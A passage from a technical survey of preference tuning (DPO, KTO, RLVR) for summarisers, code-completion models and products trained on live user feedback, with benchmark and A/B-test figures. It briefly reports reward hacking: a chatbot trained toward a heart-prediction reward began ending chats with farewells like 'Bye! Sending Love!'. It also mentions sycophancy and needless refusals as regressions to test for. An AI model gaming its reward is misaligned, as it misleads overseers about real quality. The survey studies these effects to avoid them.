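Reinforcement learning is a more natural choice when the model also has to search. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues train a 4-billion-parameter agent that decides what to search for. They train it on generated questions whose answers a program can check. AstaBrief is given its evidence and only has to write the report, so it can learn much of what it needs from stored pairs of reports.

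### When one quality costs another

Leaving out anything doubtful can make a summary more faithful but less complete, and including minor points can make it more complete but less concise. Song and colleagues measured such trade-offs by training separate models, each on pairs selected for one quality.

| Quality used to select pairs | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
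| Faithfulness | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Completeness | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
| Conciseness | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |
| Average of all three | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

In automated scoring, training for conciseness doubled the conciseness score but lowered completeness by nine points, and training for completeness made summaries slightly less faithful. Selecting preference pairs by their average score for conciseness, completeness and faithfulness improved all three, and worked better than averaging the parameters of the three specialised models.

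An average score can still rise when notes become less useful. Airbnb's classifier shortened its notes by 26.5%, and completeness fell from 0.901 to 0.868, but the overall score rose from 0.880 to 0.888 because the notes were more concise. The change may not have helped agents if the missing facts were ones they needed.

Changing the criterion can even reverse a preference label. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), an LLM judge compared two models' summaries of 200 hospital admissions on several criteria, one at a time. In 135 admissions, it had a clear preference on both missing supported facts and added supported facts, and in 102 of those (75.6%) the two criteria favoured different models. On overall clinical quality, neither model won significantly more often. A team that asks only which summary is better may therefore get labels that mix incompatible standards.

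### Building pairs that hold one quality fixed

The simplest protection is to choose pairs whose answers differ in the quality to be improved and match in the others. Take three invented summaries of the same document:

| Summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 100% | 83% |
| B | 100% | 70% | 20% | 63% |
| C | 100% | 70% | 95% | 88% |

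Under Song and colleagues' rule, A over B is a valid pair because A averages more than 80% and leads by 20 points. But A is the less faithful summary, so the pair rewards brevity over accuracy. C over A would be useful for teaching faithfulness, since the two summaries are almost equal on the other two qualities, but the rule rejects it because their averages differ by only five points. C over B is a good pair for teaching conciseness, since both summaries are fully faithful and equally complete.

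A team that scores each quality separately can therefore set a minimum gap for the quality it wants to improve and a maximum gap for the others. To improve faithfulness, it might require a gap of at least 20 points in faithfulness and at most five points in every other quality. Limiting the difference in length also helps, as it does in chat. If faithfulness must never fall, the team can also discard every pair whose chosen summary is less faithful than the rejected one, whichever quality the pair is meant to improve. Strict limits discard many pairs, but 13 summaries of one document can form 78 pairs, so the team has plenty to choose from.

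Edits offer more control than filtering, because the editor can decide what stays the same:

| Aim | Chosen summary | Rejected summary | Keep equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false statements | False statement replaced with a supported one | Original draft | Length and number of key facts |
| Fewer omissions | Minor detail replaced with a missing key fact | Original draft | Length and faithfulness |
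| Less padding | Same key facts in fewer words | Original draft | Key facts and faithfulness |

Replacing a false statement is safer than deleting it. If the chosen version is always shorter, the model can reduce its loss by writing less, whether or not the text it drops is false.

Creating rejected summaries by damaging good ones can fail to improve a summariser. When Song and colleagues trained their model on an existing dataset of 5,000 clinical pairs with artificial errors, its average score fell from 63.2% to 62.4%. Training on 5,000 pairs from their own collection of real model summaries raised it to 70.2%. They attribute the poor clinical result to that dataset's small size and narrow subject, but both sets had 5,000 pairs, so size can't explain the gap. Another possible reason is that artificial errors differ from the ones a model makes by itself. Seethakantha and colleagues avoided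 that problem by starting from the model's own drafts.

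## Tuning code assistants

A code assistant has to write code that works and make suggestions that a programmer can accept without tidying them. Tests can measure whether the code works, but not whether a suggestion is short, readable and ends in the right place. JetBrains used DPO to improve these qualities in Mellum, its code-completion models, and the editor company Zed used it to remove one particular fault from a model called Zeta. Teams have also built preference pairs for correctness by running programs, but plain DPO on such pairs has brought small gains at best, and most work on correctness has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

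### Correct code and usable suggestions

Suppose a programmer has typed the first line of a function that should return the largest number in a list. One assistant suggests a single line that does this. Another suggests a correct twelve-line loop and then starts an unrelated function. A third suggests a body that only raises a "not implemented" error.

A test of the function would accept the first two suggestions and reject the third, but an editor seldom has a test for a function that someone is still typing. A syntax check would accept all three. A judge can detect most of the differences that matter to the programmer, which a test would miss.

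### Mellum's pairs

*Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina et al., 2025) describes four-billion-parameter models that suggest one or more lines at the cursor in JetBrains' editors. The company wanted to answer 90% of requests within half a second, which ruled out a large model. The models do fill-in-the-middle completion, which means they generate the code at the cursor from the code before and after it.

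SFT had already taught the model much about when to stop. During pretraining the team cut files at random points, but for SFT it removed meaningful units of at most 700 characters, such as the body of a function or loop, and added related code from other files in the project. The average suggestion shrank from 16 lines to seven or eight.

The model still wrote verbose, hard-to-read code, and it sometimes filled an empty method with a stub that raises a "not implemented" error. Public code contains many such stubs, so training the model to imitate more of it was unlikely to stop the model from writing them.

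To build the DPO data, Pavlichenko and colleagues sampled the SFT model several times on the same input, at several temperatures so that the suggestions would differ. An LLM judge scored the suggestions to separate good ones from bad ones. Because the suggestions came from the model in training, they contained the faults that this model actually had. The team also used a parser to cut long examples into shorter snippets in a better style. They don't report the number of pairs, β or the learning rate, so the recipe is hard to copy exactly.

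The table follows the multilingual model through training. JetComplete is the company's own benchmark, and the other three are public.

| Benchmark and measure | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetComplete, exact match | 17.6 | 30.4 | 42.7 |
| JetComplete, usefulness score | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| JetComplete, character overlap | 63.9 | 74.2 | 73.6 |
| HumanEval-Infilling, tests passed | 45.8 | 55.9 | 53.8 |
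| SAFIM, tests passed | 49.6 | 52.9 | 52.2 |
| RepoBench, edit similarity | 67.4 | 65.1 | 57.7 |

In offline tests of released models, the DPO-tuned model beat several larger open models on JetComplete, including DeepSeek-Coder 5.7B, which scored 39.6 for exact match. Some of the larger models did badly because they kept generating past the end of the block. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored only 3.2, below the 8.5 of its 1.5B version.

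### Why Mellum's scores disagree

The usefulness score is the number of lines, counted from the top of the suggestion, that closely match some line of the original code before the first line that doesn't, divided by the total number of lines in the suggestion. A five-line suggestion whose first three lines match and whose fourth doesn't scores 0.6. For multi-line suggestions, the score agreed with human ratings better than exact match did, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.61 against 0.28.

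This ratio gives 1.0 to a model that writes one correct line where the programmer needed ten, so writing less can raise the score. Pavlichenko and colleagues reply that exact match rose too, and a suggestion that stops early can't match exactly. That is a good answer, but an exact match also has to end where the original segment ends, and the same in-house tool chose those endpoints for both the SFT examples and the benchmark. Part of the gain therefore reflects agreement with JetBrains' own idea of where a suggestion should stop. Character overlap didn't improve, which also suggests that DPO taught the model more about when to stop than about how to write code. Learning when to stop is useful for this product, since the editor cuts off anything beyond the current block.

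The team gives several reasons why the public benchmarks show no gain. RepoBench scores only the next line, so it does not measure whether a model stops at the right point. RepoBench also assumes more context than Mellum's 8,000-token limit allows. SAFIM includes natural-language descriptions, whereas Mellum was trained mostly on code.

These reasons explain why DPO might not help on the public benchmarks, but not why it lowered scores. The context limit and the pretraining text were the same before and after DPO, yet RepoBench similarity fell by 7.4 points. DPO must have changed the first line of the suggestions as well as their length. Perhaps the preference for short snippets also made the model favour shorter lines, though nobody has tested this. The Python-only model lost only 3.6 points on RepoBench and gained 0.4 on HumanEval-Infilling. A team that trains a completion model for brevity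 should also test next-line completion.

JetBrains runs similar models in the cloud for hundreds of thousands of developers. Its live figures compare them with its older local models, which are 40 times smaller and run on the user's computer. In Python, completion produced 39% of the code with the cloud model and 25% with the local one. The share of suggestions that developers accepted was also higher with the cloud model in Python, at 34% compared with 26%, but lower in Go, at 38% compared with 42%. The two systems differ in size, hardware and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of DPO. Although Mellum is a live product, all the evidence for its DPO stage is offline.

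### Zeta and its successors

Zed's model predicts the programmer's next edit, which may be a deletion or a change some lines away from the cursor. It takes the recent edits and rewrites the code around the cursor to include the predicted changes. It can therefore damage code in more ways than a model that only inserts text.

Zed (2025) built the first version from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with LoRA. The company began SFT with about 50 synthetic examples from Claude, shipped an early model to its own staff, and collected about 400 good examples from their work. When given a small piece of a larger file, the model still sometimes made deletions or insertions unrelated to what the user was doing. Adding more good examples didn't seem to help.

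Unlike an SFT example, a preference pair can include the unwanted deletion in its rejected answer. Zed ran DPO on about 150 carefully selected examples and reports a significant improvement on the difficult cases, but gives no figures. A developer can read a dataset that size in an afternoon, which helps when the aim is to fix one fault. Zed's model card, *Edit Prediction*, links to the dataset and the code for both training stages.

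Zed trained the next version, Zeta2, by distillation, and the method it described did not include DPO. Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* reports that Zeta2 learned from nearly 100,000 examples, compared with about 500 for the first model. Users who had opted in supplied the starting situations, and a teacher model, which Zed's *How We Developed Zeta2* identifies as Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted the edit for each one. Zeta2 learned to reproduce those predictions. Its acceptance rate was 30% better than the first model's, but Zed had also changed the base model and given it more context, so the figure doesn't show that distillation works better than DPO.

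The new method introduced a fault, in that the teacher often mistook half-typed words for errors and tried to remove them. Zeta2 learned to do the same. Zed rewrote the teacher's instructions and gave the model a more detailed record of recent edits. According to *How We Built Zeta2* (Kunkle, 2026), simple rules also flag predictions that undo what the user has just typed, and a second frontier model repairs them. Only the repaired version becomes a training example. The faulty prediction and its repair would make a natural preference pair, since they share a context and differ in a known fault. But these pairs would show the teacher's mistakes, and Zeta2 might make different ones.

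In March 2026 Zed was testing DPO for later versions. Zeta2.1, released in May, reduced output by two thirds and the typical response time by 28%, and the acceptance rate rose by 0.51%. Zed credits these improvements to a new output format in which the model rewrites only the region it is changing. The announcement doesn't mention DPO.

### Pairs made by running programs

When the aim is correctness, a computer can label the preference data. Developers give the model a programming problem, sample several programs, run them all against the same tests, and pair one that passes, as the preferred response, with one that fails.

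The number of pairs depends on how hard the problems are. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n attempts include at least one success and one failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

A preference pair can be built from one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, eight attempts will include at least one of each 99% of the time when p is 0.5, but only 34% of the time when p is 0.05 or 0.95. Problems that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore contribute few pairs. The missing program can be taken from another source, but the pair then no longer compares two of the model's own attempts.

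Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open code models from 2024, is a well-known example of DPO on such data. After SFT, its developers generated tests for self-contained problems and ran the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that supported Python, Java and several other languages. Much useful code can't run by itself because it needs a database or the rest of a project, so an LLM judge chose the better version in those cases. The developers then mixed the code pairs with general ones and ran offline DPO on the combined set.

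A model can write tests for a dataset that has none. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) compared these synthetic tests with a dataset's existing tests on a DeepSeek-Coder chat model. It created the synthetic tests using self-consistency, which treats the output that most sampled programs agree on as correct.

| Training | APPS | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
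| Starting model | 14.3 | 75.6 | 73.9 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's solutions | 15.4 | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| DPO, the dataset's own tests | 16.3 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| DPO, synthetic tests | 16.8 | 76.2 | 75.9 |

APPS supplied the training problems, and the other two columns are standard sets of short Python tasks. The synthetic tests worked at least as well as the original tests. All the gains are small, and agreement among programs is not a reliable sign of correctness when most of them make the same mistake.

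### How a whole-program pair penalises correct lines

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IterPref*, give the example of a function that should return the mean, sample variance and standard deviation of a list of ages. The failing version's only error is that it divides by the number of ages instead of that number minus one.

Ordinary DPO treats the whole failing program as the rejected answer. The code before the mistake is the same in both programs, so it cancels in the margin, but the code after it doesn't. Training therefore lowers the probability of the correct text that follows the mistake, as it does with the mathematics solutions that differ in one digit. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) objects that this penalises correct tokens unrelated to the error.

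Most of the penalty on a failing program can fall on correct code. Suppose a failing program shares its first 40 tokens with the passing one, then has ten wrong tokens followed by 100 correct ones. The shared tokens cancel in the loss, which pushes down the other 110, of which 100 are correct. The problem is usually worse when the model wrote the two programs independently, because they differ from the first few lines and almost nothing cancels. With a large number of pairs, the model can still learn which tokens go with failure, because correct lines also appear in passing programs.

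Programmers often ask a code assistant to continue a file that already contains a bug, and a model that has learned to write odd code after an error would be less useful for this task.

### Pairs that mark the fault

IterPref builds its preference pairs from debugging. GPT-4o wrote programming tasks with solutions and tests, and 36.7% of the solutions passed at the first attempt. A model then revised each failing program using its error message, and after up to five rounds 67.5% passed. The team used the working version as the chosen answer and a random earlier version as the rejected one, and marked what had changed with a line-by-line comparison. They then removed pairs that differed only in details such as comments, formatting or variable names, which left 59,302 pairs.

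The margin then includes the whole chosen program but only the changed lines of the rejected one:

margin = β × [log-ratio(chosen program) − log-ratio(changed lines of rejected program)]

The loss excludes the correct lines of the failing program, so it does not lower their probability. The table shows the results for two chat models, and the average is over nine benchmark scores.

| Model and benchmark | Before | Plain DPO | IterPref |
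|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B, HumanEval | 75.6 | 69.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B, average | 45.5 | 45.5 | 48.8 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B, HumanEval | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.6 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B, average | 49.3 | 47.0 | 52.5 |

Plain DPO left one average unchanged and lowered the other. Another possible reason for IterPref's lead is that lines shared by both programs no longer cancel in its loss. The loss therefore also rewards the model for making the entire chosen program more likely, much as SFT would. But when Wu and colleagues added an SFT term to plain DPO, the averages fell further, to 43.6 and 46.0, so imitation alone is unlikely to explain IterPref's lead.

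*Focused-DPO* (2025) keeps all the code in the loss but gives more weight to the part where errors tend to occur. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* uses the same task as Mellum, in which the prompt includes the code before and after the gap. The two responses in a pair then differ only in the middle, and training can't penalise the correct code that follows because the model doesn't have to write it.

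### Labels for single functions

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) is the most recent comparison. Its unit is the function, which a program can test separately.

The team first had a 32-billion-parameter model rewrite each reference solution as several small functions and generate tests for each one. They kept only tests that the reference passed. The model in training then received an outline of each program, with the function bodies removed, and filled it in eight times. To label a function, the team inserted it into the reference program and recorded whether it passed its tests. They also labelled each whole program using the dataset's original tests.

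The training method is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. The new version adds a second term to the loss that raises the probability of each correct function and lowers that of each faulty one, even when both are in the same program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two hard benchmarks. Target-DPO is a later name for IterPref.

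| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, BigCodeBench Hard | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, BigCodeBench Hard | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 12.7 |
| DPO | 11.5 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Target-DPO | 10.8 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| KTO | 11.5 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| KTO with function labels | 12.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 13.1 |

Function labels give the best result in every column, but by very little. BigCodeBench Hard has only 148 problems, so the 11.3% lead over ordinary KTO that the paper reports for the 3B model amounts to two problems. The two methods ranked in the same order across three random seeds, which is some evidence that the difference is real. All the runs used LoRA with learning rates of 10⁻⁶ or less, and LoRA usually needs a far higher rate, so perhaps none of the methods changed the models much. IterPref's large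 advantage in the original study also disappears here, but it isn't clear why, because the models, data and settings all differ.

A separate experiment gives much better evidence that the functions labelled bad are the real faults. It used failing programs that contained both good and bad functions. Replacing the functions labelled bad with the reference versions repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled good repaired 1.2%.

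Nechnech and colleagues also tried replacing the tests with an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini. It agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones, so it rejected almost half of the correct code. Training on its labels lowered the scores, especially on the hard benchmarks. A team that needs correctness labels should run the code wherever it can and keep the LLM judge for qualities that execution doesn't reveal.

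Tests also have gaps. Some programs passed the dataset's tests even though one of their functions failed its own tests, for instance because the dataset's tests didn't cover an unusual input. Removing these conflicting cases from training eliminated the gain over KTO on BigCodeBench Hard.

### Explaining a repair to a beginner

A student who submits a broken program needs to know what is wrong and why the correction works, and a fix without an explanation doesn't teach that. In *Beyond Correct Patches*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a model to give such explanations.

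The team started from 53 beginners' C++ solutions to three exercises and made 534 variants by changing names and layout. Three language models wrote feedback on each, along with a corrected program. GPT-4 then rated the feedback from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including brevity, clarity and whether a student could act on it. They accepted feedback if the corrected program passed all its tests and the ratings averaged at least 4. Pairing accepted feedback with rejected feedback gave 6,284 pairs.

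The team trained CodeLlama 7B with plain DPO and with its own version, DPO-F+, which adds a reward model's scores to the loss.

| Measure | Before | DPO | DPO-F+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected program passes, first attempt | 8.4% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| Text finds the cause and a valid fix, according to experts | 50% | 57% | 66% |
| Average rating by GPT-4 | 3.09 | 3.18 | 3.79 |
| Developers' first choice | 22.6% | 23.1% | 54.3% |

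The last row comes from 200 developers who compared the three models' feedback on the same code. Experts found plain DPO's feedback more accurate than the untrained model's, but the developers liked it hardly any better. They noticed an improvement only with the reward model.

The reason the reward model helped is uncertain. DPO-F+ adds a fixed amount to each pair's margin, equal to λ times the difference in reward between the two answers. Under the published formula, clear wins then produce smaller updates than near-ties, the opposite of what Fang and colleagues say. A pair's weight becomes σ(−(margin + λ × reward difference)), so at the start of training a tie has a weight of 0.5 and a pair with an added 2 has a weight of 0.12. Park and colleagues' length correction uses the same arithmetic to weaken a signal. Either the software differs from the published formula or the improvement has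 another cause.

The test is also narrow because the same three exercises appear in both training and testing, although the team kept each student's script and its variants together when dividing the data. This suits a course that sets the same exercises every year. A second experiment, on real GitHub issues, used separate data. Of 300 issues, the untrained model fixed six, the DPO model 15 and the DPO-F+ model 20, all with help from a much stronger model in finding the relevant code. This is a research experiment on an old model, but it shows DPO applied to the part of a coding product that tests do not cover.

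### Why correctness training moved to RLVR

Execution-based DPO loses its main efficiency advantage over RLVR once it has to use freshly sampled programs. Nechnech and colleagues sampled new candidates for each model they trained, and found that adding other models' programs made DeepSeek-Coder worse. A team that has built the sandbox, collected the tests and sampled the programs already has most of what RLVR requires.

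RLVR also uses more of those samples. If one of eight programs passes, a DPO pair uses that program and one of the seven failures. GRPO compares all eight with the group's average reward of 0.125, so the successful program gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125 before any rescaling. It can then repeat this with programs from the updated model. PPO also did far better than DPO in earlier comparisons on programming contests, and *ACECODER* (2025) extends reinforcement learning to problems for which a model has to synthesise the tests.

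Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also penalises correct lines in failing programs, because it scores the whole program. It has more chances than DPO to average out this error, since the same correct lines keep appearing in programs that pass. When every attempt passes or every attempt fails, RLVR provides no training signal, and DPO has no pair to train on.

DPO can still improve correctness before RLVR begins, as it did for Olmo 3, but its clearest use in code products is to choose between programs that all work. If both programs in a pair pass the same tests, the model can learn to prefer the shorter or more readable one with less risk of making its code less correct. When the aim is speed, running the programs can also show which one to prefer. Code-Optimise, which Wu and colleagues used as a baseline, uses both running time and test results. Code in an editor often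 can't be run yet, but the team can at least require both suggestions to parse before asking a judge which is better.

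## Using live feedback and measuring the result in a product

A popular product collects far more feedback than a team of annotators could, but little of it comes as two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Usually a user sees one answer and does nothing. Alibaba and Meta have both trained models with DPO on what users did, and both report better results in live tests. Only Alibaba's tests come close to measuring the effect of DPO itself.

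### What products record

| Record | Usual reading | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Click | The text was attractive | The item was popular or sat at the top of the page |
| Accepted suggestion | The code was right | The developer accepts most suggestions |
| Edited answer | The original had a fault | The editor's taste |
| Heart or thumbs-up | The answer was good | The user was saying goodbye |
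| Complaint or dismissal | The answer was bad | A slip of the finger |

Users rarely rate a chatbot's messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages, often to end a conversation on a friendly note. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and treated every message without one as a negative example. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom react warmly to a refusal.

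Whether a suggestion is accepted can depend more on the user than on the suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses 66,239 suggestions that 113 developers at a large technology company had accepted or rejected. Acceptance varied significantly with the developer's and the project's past acceptance rates, but not with the suggestion's length. A small neural network that was not given the suggestion's text predicted 92% of decisions correctly on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. An acceptance from a developer who rarely accepts suggestions is therefore stronger evidence of quality than one from a developer who accepts nearly all of them.

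Corrections, like those Airbnb collects, come closer to preference pairs. But *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* estimates that 37.2% of the actions rejected by support staff at T-Tech were acceptable. In those cases, the staff had softened the wording, added an optional check or taken another permitted route. Many pairs also repeated the same swap, such as clicking a button instead of sending a message, so DPO could lower its loss by favouring clicks everywhere. This helps explain why DPO made T-Tech's model less accurate. SFT worked better. Adding 40,000 corrections to 170,000 ordinary examples raised accuracy on previously rejected cases from 14.9% to 25.7% and barely changed accuracy on ordinary cases.

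Users can react only to what they see, and popular items get most of the views. Some outcomes also arrive late. Han and colleagues count new users as retained if they are still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. By then, each user has read many answers, and nobody can tell which one mattered. The team may also have replaced the model by then, so the feedback would be on answers that the current model wouldn't produce.

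### Learning from single ratings

KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is designed for answers that users rate one at a time. It compares each answer's log-ratio with a baseline that estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model in general. Training pushes answers marked good above the baseline and answers marked bad below it. The rarer label gets more weight. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, each good answer counts 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. In an offline test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers.

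If users gave hearts at the rate Meta saw, there would be one good answer for every thousand others, a far greater imbalance than in that test. A missing rating also doesn't mean the user disliked the answer, so a team using KTO should probably take its bad examples from explicit complaints and leave out unrated messages.

### Alibaba's advertising titles

An online shop can show different customers different titles for the same product, so it can collect true comparisons from clicks. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall group did this with Qwen2.5 7B. Whenever a generated title had a higher click rate than the product's human-written title, the group used the generated title as the chosen answer and the human-written one as the rejected answer.

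The first attempt used 50,000 pairs from live tests and plain DPO. The trained model's titles beat the human ones on only 42.1% of products. The team blamed the result on products with few views and tested this by training separate models on products with different numbers of views. On a test set of frequently viewed products, where guessing would pick the better title 50% of the time, the models picked it 52.3% of the time after training on products with up to 100 views, 54.9% with 101 to 500 views, and 57.6% with more than 500.

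Clicks are a poor way to compare titles when a product has few views. If six titles share a product's 100 views equally, each gets about 17. A title with a true click rate of 3% then has a 60% chance of getting no clicks, so a single click usually decides which title wins.

For the main experiment, the team generated five titles for each of 200,000 products by imitating the styles of successful advertisements. It tested them for two weeks on 5% of the platform's traffic and ran an identical test on a second group of customers. This produced 500,000 pairs. The team then multiplied each pair's DPO loss by two weights:

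- The confidence weight is 1 if the generated title also won in the second group, and 0.5 if it didn't.
- The gain weight is the title's lead in click rate, divided by the largest lead for that product and multiplied by 2.5.

Each trained model then wrote titles for a million new products, which ran against the human titles for another two weeks.

| Method | Products on which the generated title won | Change in click rate |
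|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the closest example, no feedback | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| SFT on the best title for each product | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Plain DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO with confidence weight | 58.5% | +3.79% |
| DPO with both weights | 60.2% | +4.76% |

This is the best live evidence for DPO in any published product, because the methods learned from the same feedback and were tested in the same kind of way. But DPO didn't start from the SFT model, so the table compares two ways of using clicks and doesn't show exactly what DPO added to its starting point.

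Noise can't be the whole reason for the early failure, since plain DPO won 56.0% of the time here without any weighting, though with ten times as many pairs. The confidence weight is a mild filter. If two titles are equally good, the second group will repeat the first group's result about half the time by chance, so a meaningless pair keeps an average weight of 0.75. The gain weight ignores views, so the best title for a rarely seen product gets the full 2.5. A weight that grew with the number of views might work better.

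The pairs also share a weakness with delta learning pairs. A machine wrote every chosen title and a person wrote every rejected one, so DPO could learn the difference in style. Chen and colleagues say the human titles were often stuffed with keywords while the generated ones were concise, so this difference may account for part of the gain. Pairing two generated titles would remove this difference.

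Alibaba has used the weighted version on all of the platform's traffic since late 2024. Click rates are 1.11% higher than with human titles, and revenue per thousand views is 1.02% higher. Both gains are well below the 4.76% rise in the test, and the team doesn't explain the difference.

### Shape Your Feed

Meta's Shape Your Feed lets people say what they want to see more or less of in a social media feed. The system keeps a written profile of these wishes, and a Llama 3 8B model scores candidate posts against it. The system then removes posts that score too low and reorders the rest (Xu, Ding and colleagues, *Shape Your Feed*, 2026).

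Few users complain explicitly, so the team had several LLM judges fill in the missing labels by majority vote. The judges labelled all the SFT data. The DPO pairs came from users' reactions, or from the judges when there were none. Meta repeats the DPO stage as new feedback arrives. The table shows how well each version recognised posts that matched a user's wishes. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

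| Version | Test labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with a few examples | LLM judges | 47.1 | 60.2 | 53.0 |
| SFT | LLM judges | 78.2 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| SFT and DPO | LLM judges | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| SFT and DPO | People | 75.6 | 74.7 | 75.1 |

Most of the improvement came from SFT. DPO mainly helped the model find matching posts that it had missed.

The same judges labelled the training data and the test set in the first three rows. A model that learned the judges' mistakes would be marked correct for repeating them, so some of DPO's 2.5-point gain may reflect closer agreement with the judges rather than better judgement. The 1,029 human-labelled examples in the last row are a useful check on the final model, but Xu and colleagues give no SFT score on them, so DPO's gain on human labels is unknown.

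Meta ran a live test for several months with adult users in the United States and Canada. Dismissals of posts fell by 1.70% and dislikes by 2.74%, compared with the existing feed. Dismissals didn't fall in an extra group that got only the new feedback buttons, so the gain came from acting on the feedback. No group received the SFT model without DPO.

Repeated training on this feedback misses posts that the system wrongly removes. Users can't click on or complain about a post they never see, so the mistake never reaches the training data. Showing a small random sample of the removed posts would reveal such errors, but it would also annoy some users.

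### Asking developers to choose between two suggestions

A code editor can collect true preference pairs by showing two suggestions at once. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *Copilot Arena*, a Visual Studio Code extension that stacks two models' suggestions in random order. Developers press Tab to accept the upper suggestion or Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, or they ignore both and keep typing. The team used these choices to rank ten models, but the same records could supply DPO pairs.

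The display slows the editor down because it waits for both suggestions, and developers were less likely to choose either one as the wait grew. The team cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by showing slow combinations of models less often. That is still about twice the half-second limit JetBrains set for Mellum. A team comparing two samples from its own fast model would have less of a problem with delay, though it would still have to generate both.

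In three months the extension served 4.5 million suggestions to 1,642 users and collected 11,604 votes, or about one for every 390 suggestions. Developers chose the upper suggestion 86% of the time. They took a median of six seconds to choose the upper one and nine to choose the lower, so they weren't just pressing Tab by reflex.

Randomising the order makes the ranking of models fair, but each vote still reflects position more than quality. Suppose developers would prefer suggestion A to B 60% of the time if position had no effect. If the upper position shifts the odds by as much as it did in Copilot Arena, they choose A about 90% of the time when it is on top and 20% when it is below, or 55% on average. A vote for the lower suggestion is then for the better one 67% of the time, compared with only 53% for a vote for the upper one. Training should therefore give more weight to votes for the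 lower suggestion.

### Checks before a live test

Offline testing needs prompts held out of training and a judge that didn't label the training pairs, preferably from a different model family. People should still label a sample, because judges from different companies can share a bias towards long answers. The team should run the same test on both the SFT and DPO checkpoints.

Overlap between training and testing also affects reward models, because a score that works well for choosing between models becomes much less trustworthy once a model has trained on it. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts over ten versions of the chatbot. But the team hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts. When it did use the score as a reward, training the chatbot strongly towards it produced farewells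 such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

The DPO checkpoint should also pass tests for regressions, including answer length, sycophancy and needless refusals, before real users see it. A gradual release then limits the damage from problems the tests missed. T-Tech's system first proposed actions for staff to approve. Next, it carried out the actions that a second model scored highly, and a person checked the end of each case. Only later did it complete cases alone. The company monitors each type of customer request separately. If a measure such as customer satisfaction gets worse for one type, staff take over those requests until the company has retrained the model.

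### Designing the live test

Random assignment is the most reliable way to compare two versions, and it should normally be by person. If the same customer gets a different model with every message, nobody can tell which one caused a later complaint. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* describes such a test, in which T-Tech assigned about 15,500 customers to each group for a week and checked that the groups had looked alike beforehand. Automation cut the time staff spent per customer by 39% (95% confidence interval 35% to 42%).

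Quality has to be measured separately from time saved, because a worse assistant can also save time. T-Tech's reviewers scored 400 conversations a day from 0 to 100 without knowing which system had handled them. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about three points, and narrowing it to one point would take roughly 3,500 conversations.

Random assignment is sometimes impractical, for instance when colleagues share the same notes. A company can then introduce the new model at some sites and compare the change there with the change elsewhere, as Airbnb did when it measured handling time. If handling time falls from 20 to 18 minutes at the pilot sites and from 20 to 19 at the others, the estimated effect is a reduction of one minute. This works only if handling time would have changed by the same amount at both groups of sites without the new model.

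### How many users a small change needs

Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that developers reject about 70% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions. Suppose a team starts from the same 30% acceptance rate and wants to detect a rise to 31%. The usual formula for the number of suggestions in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

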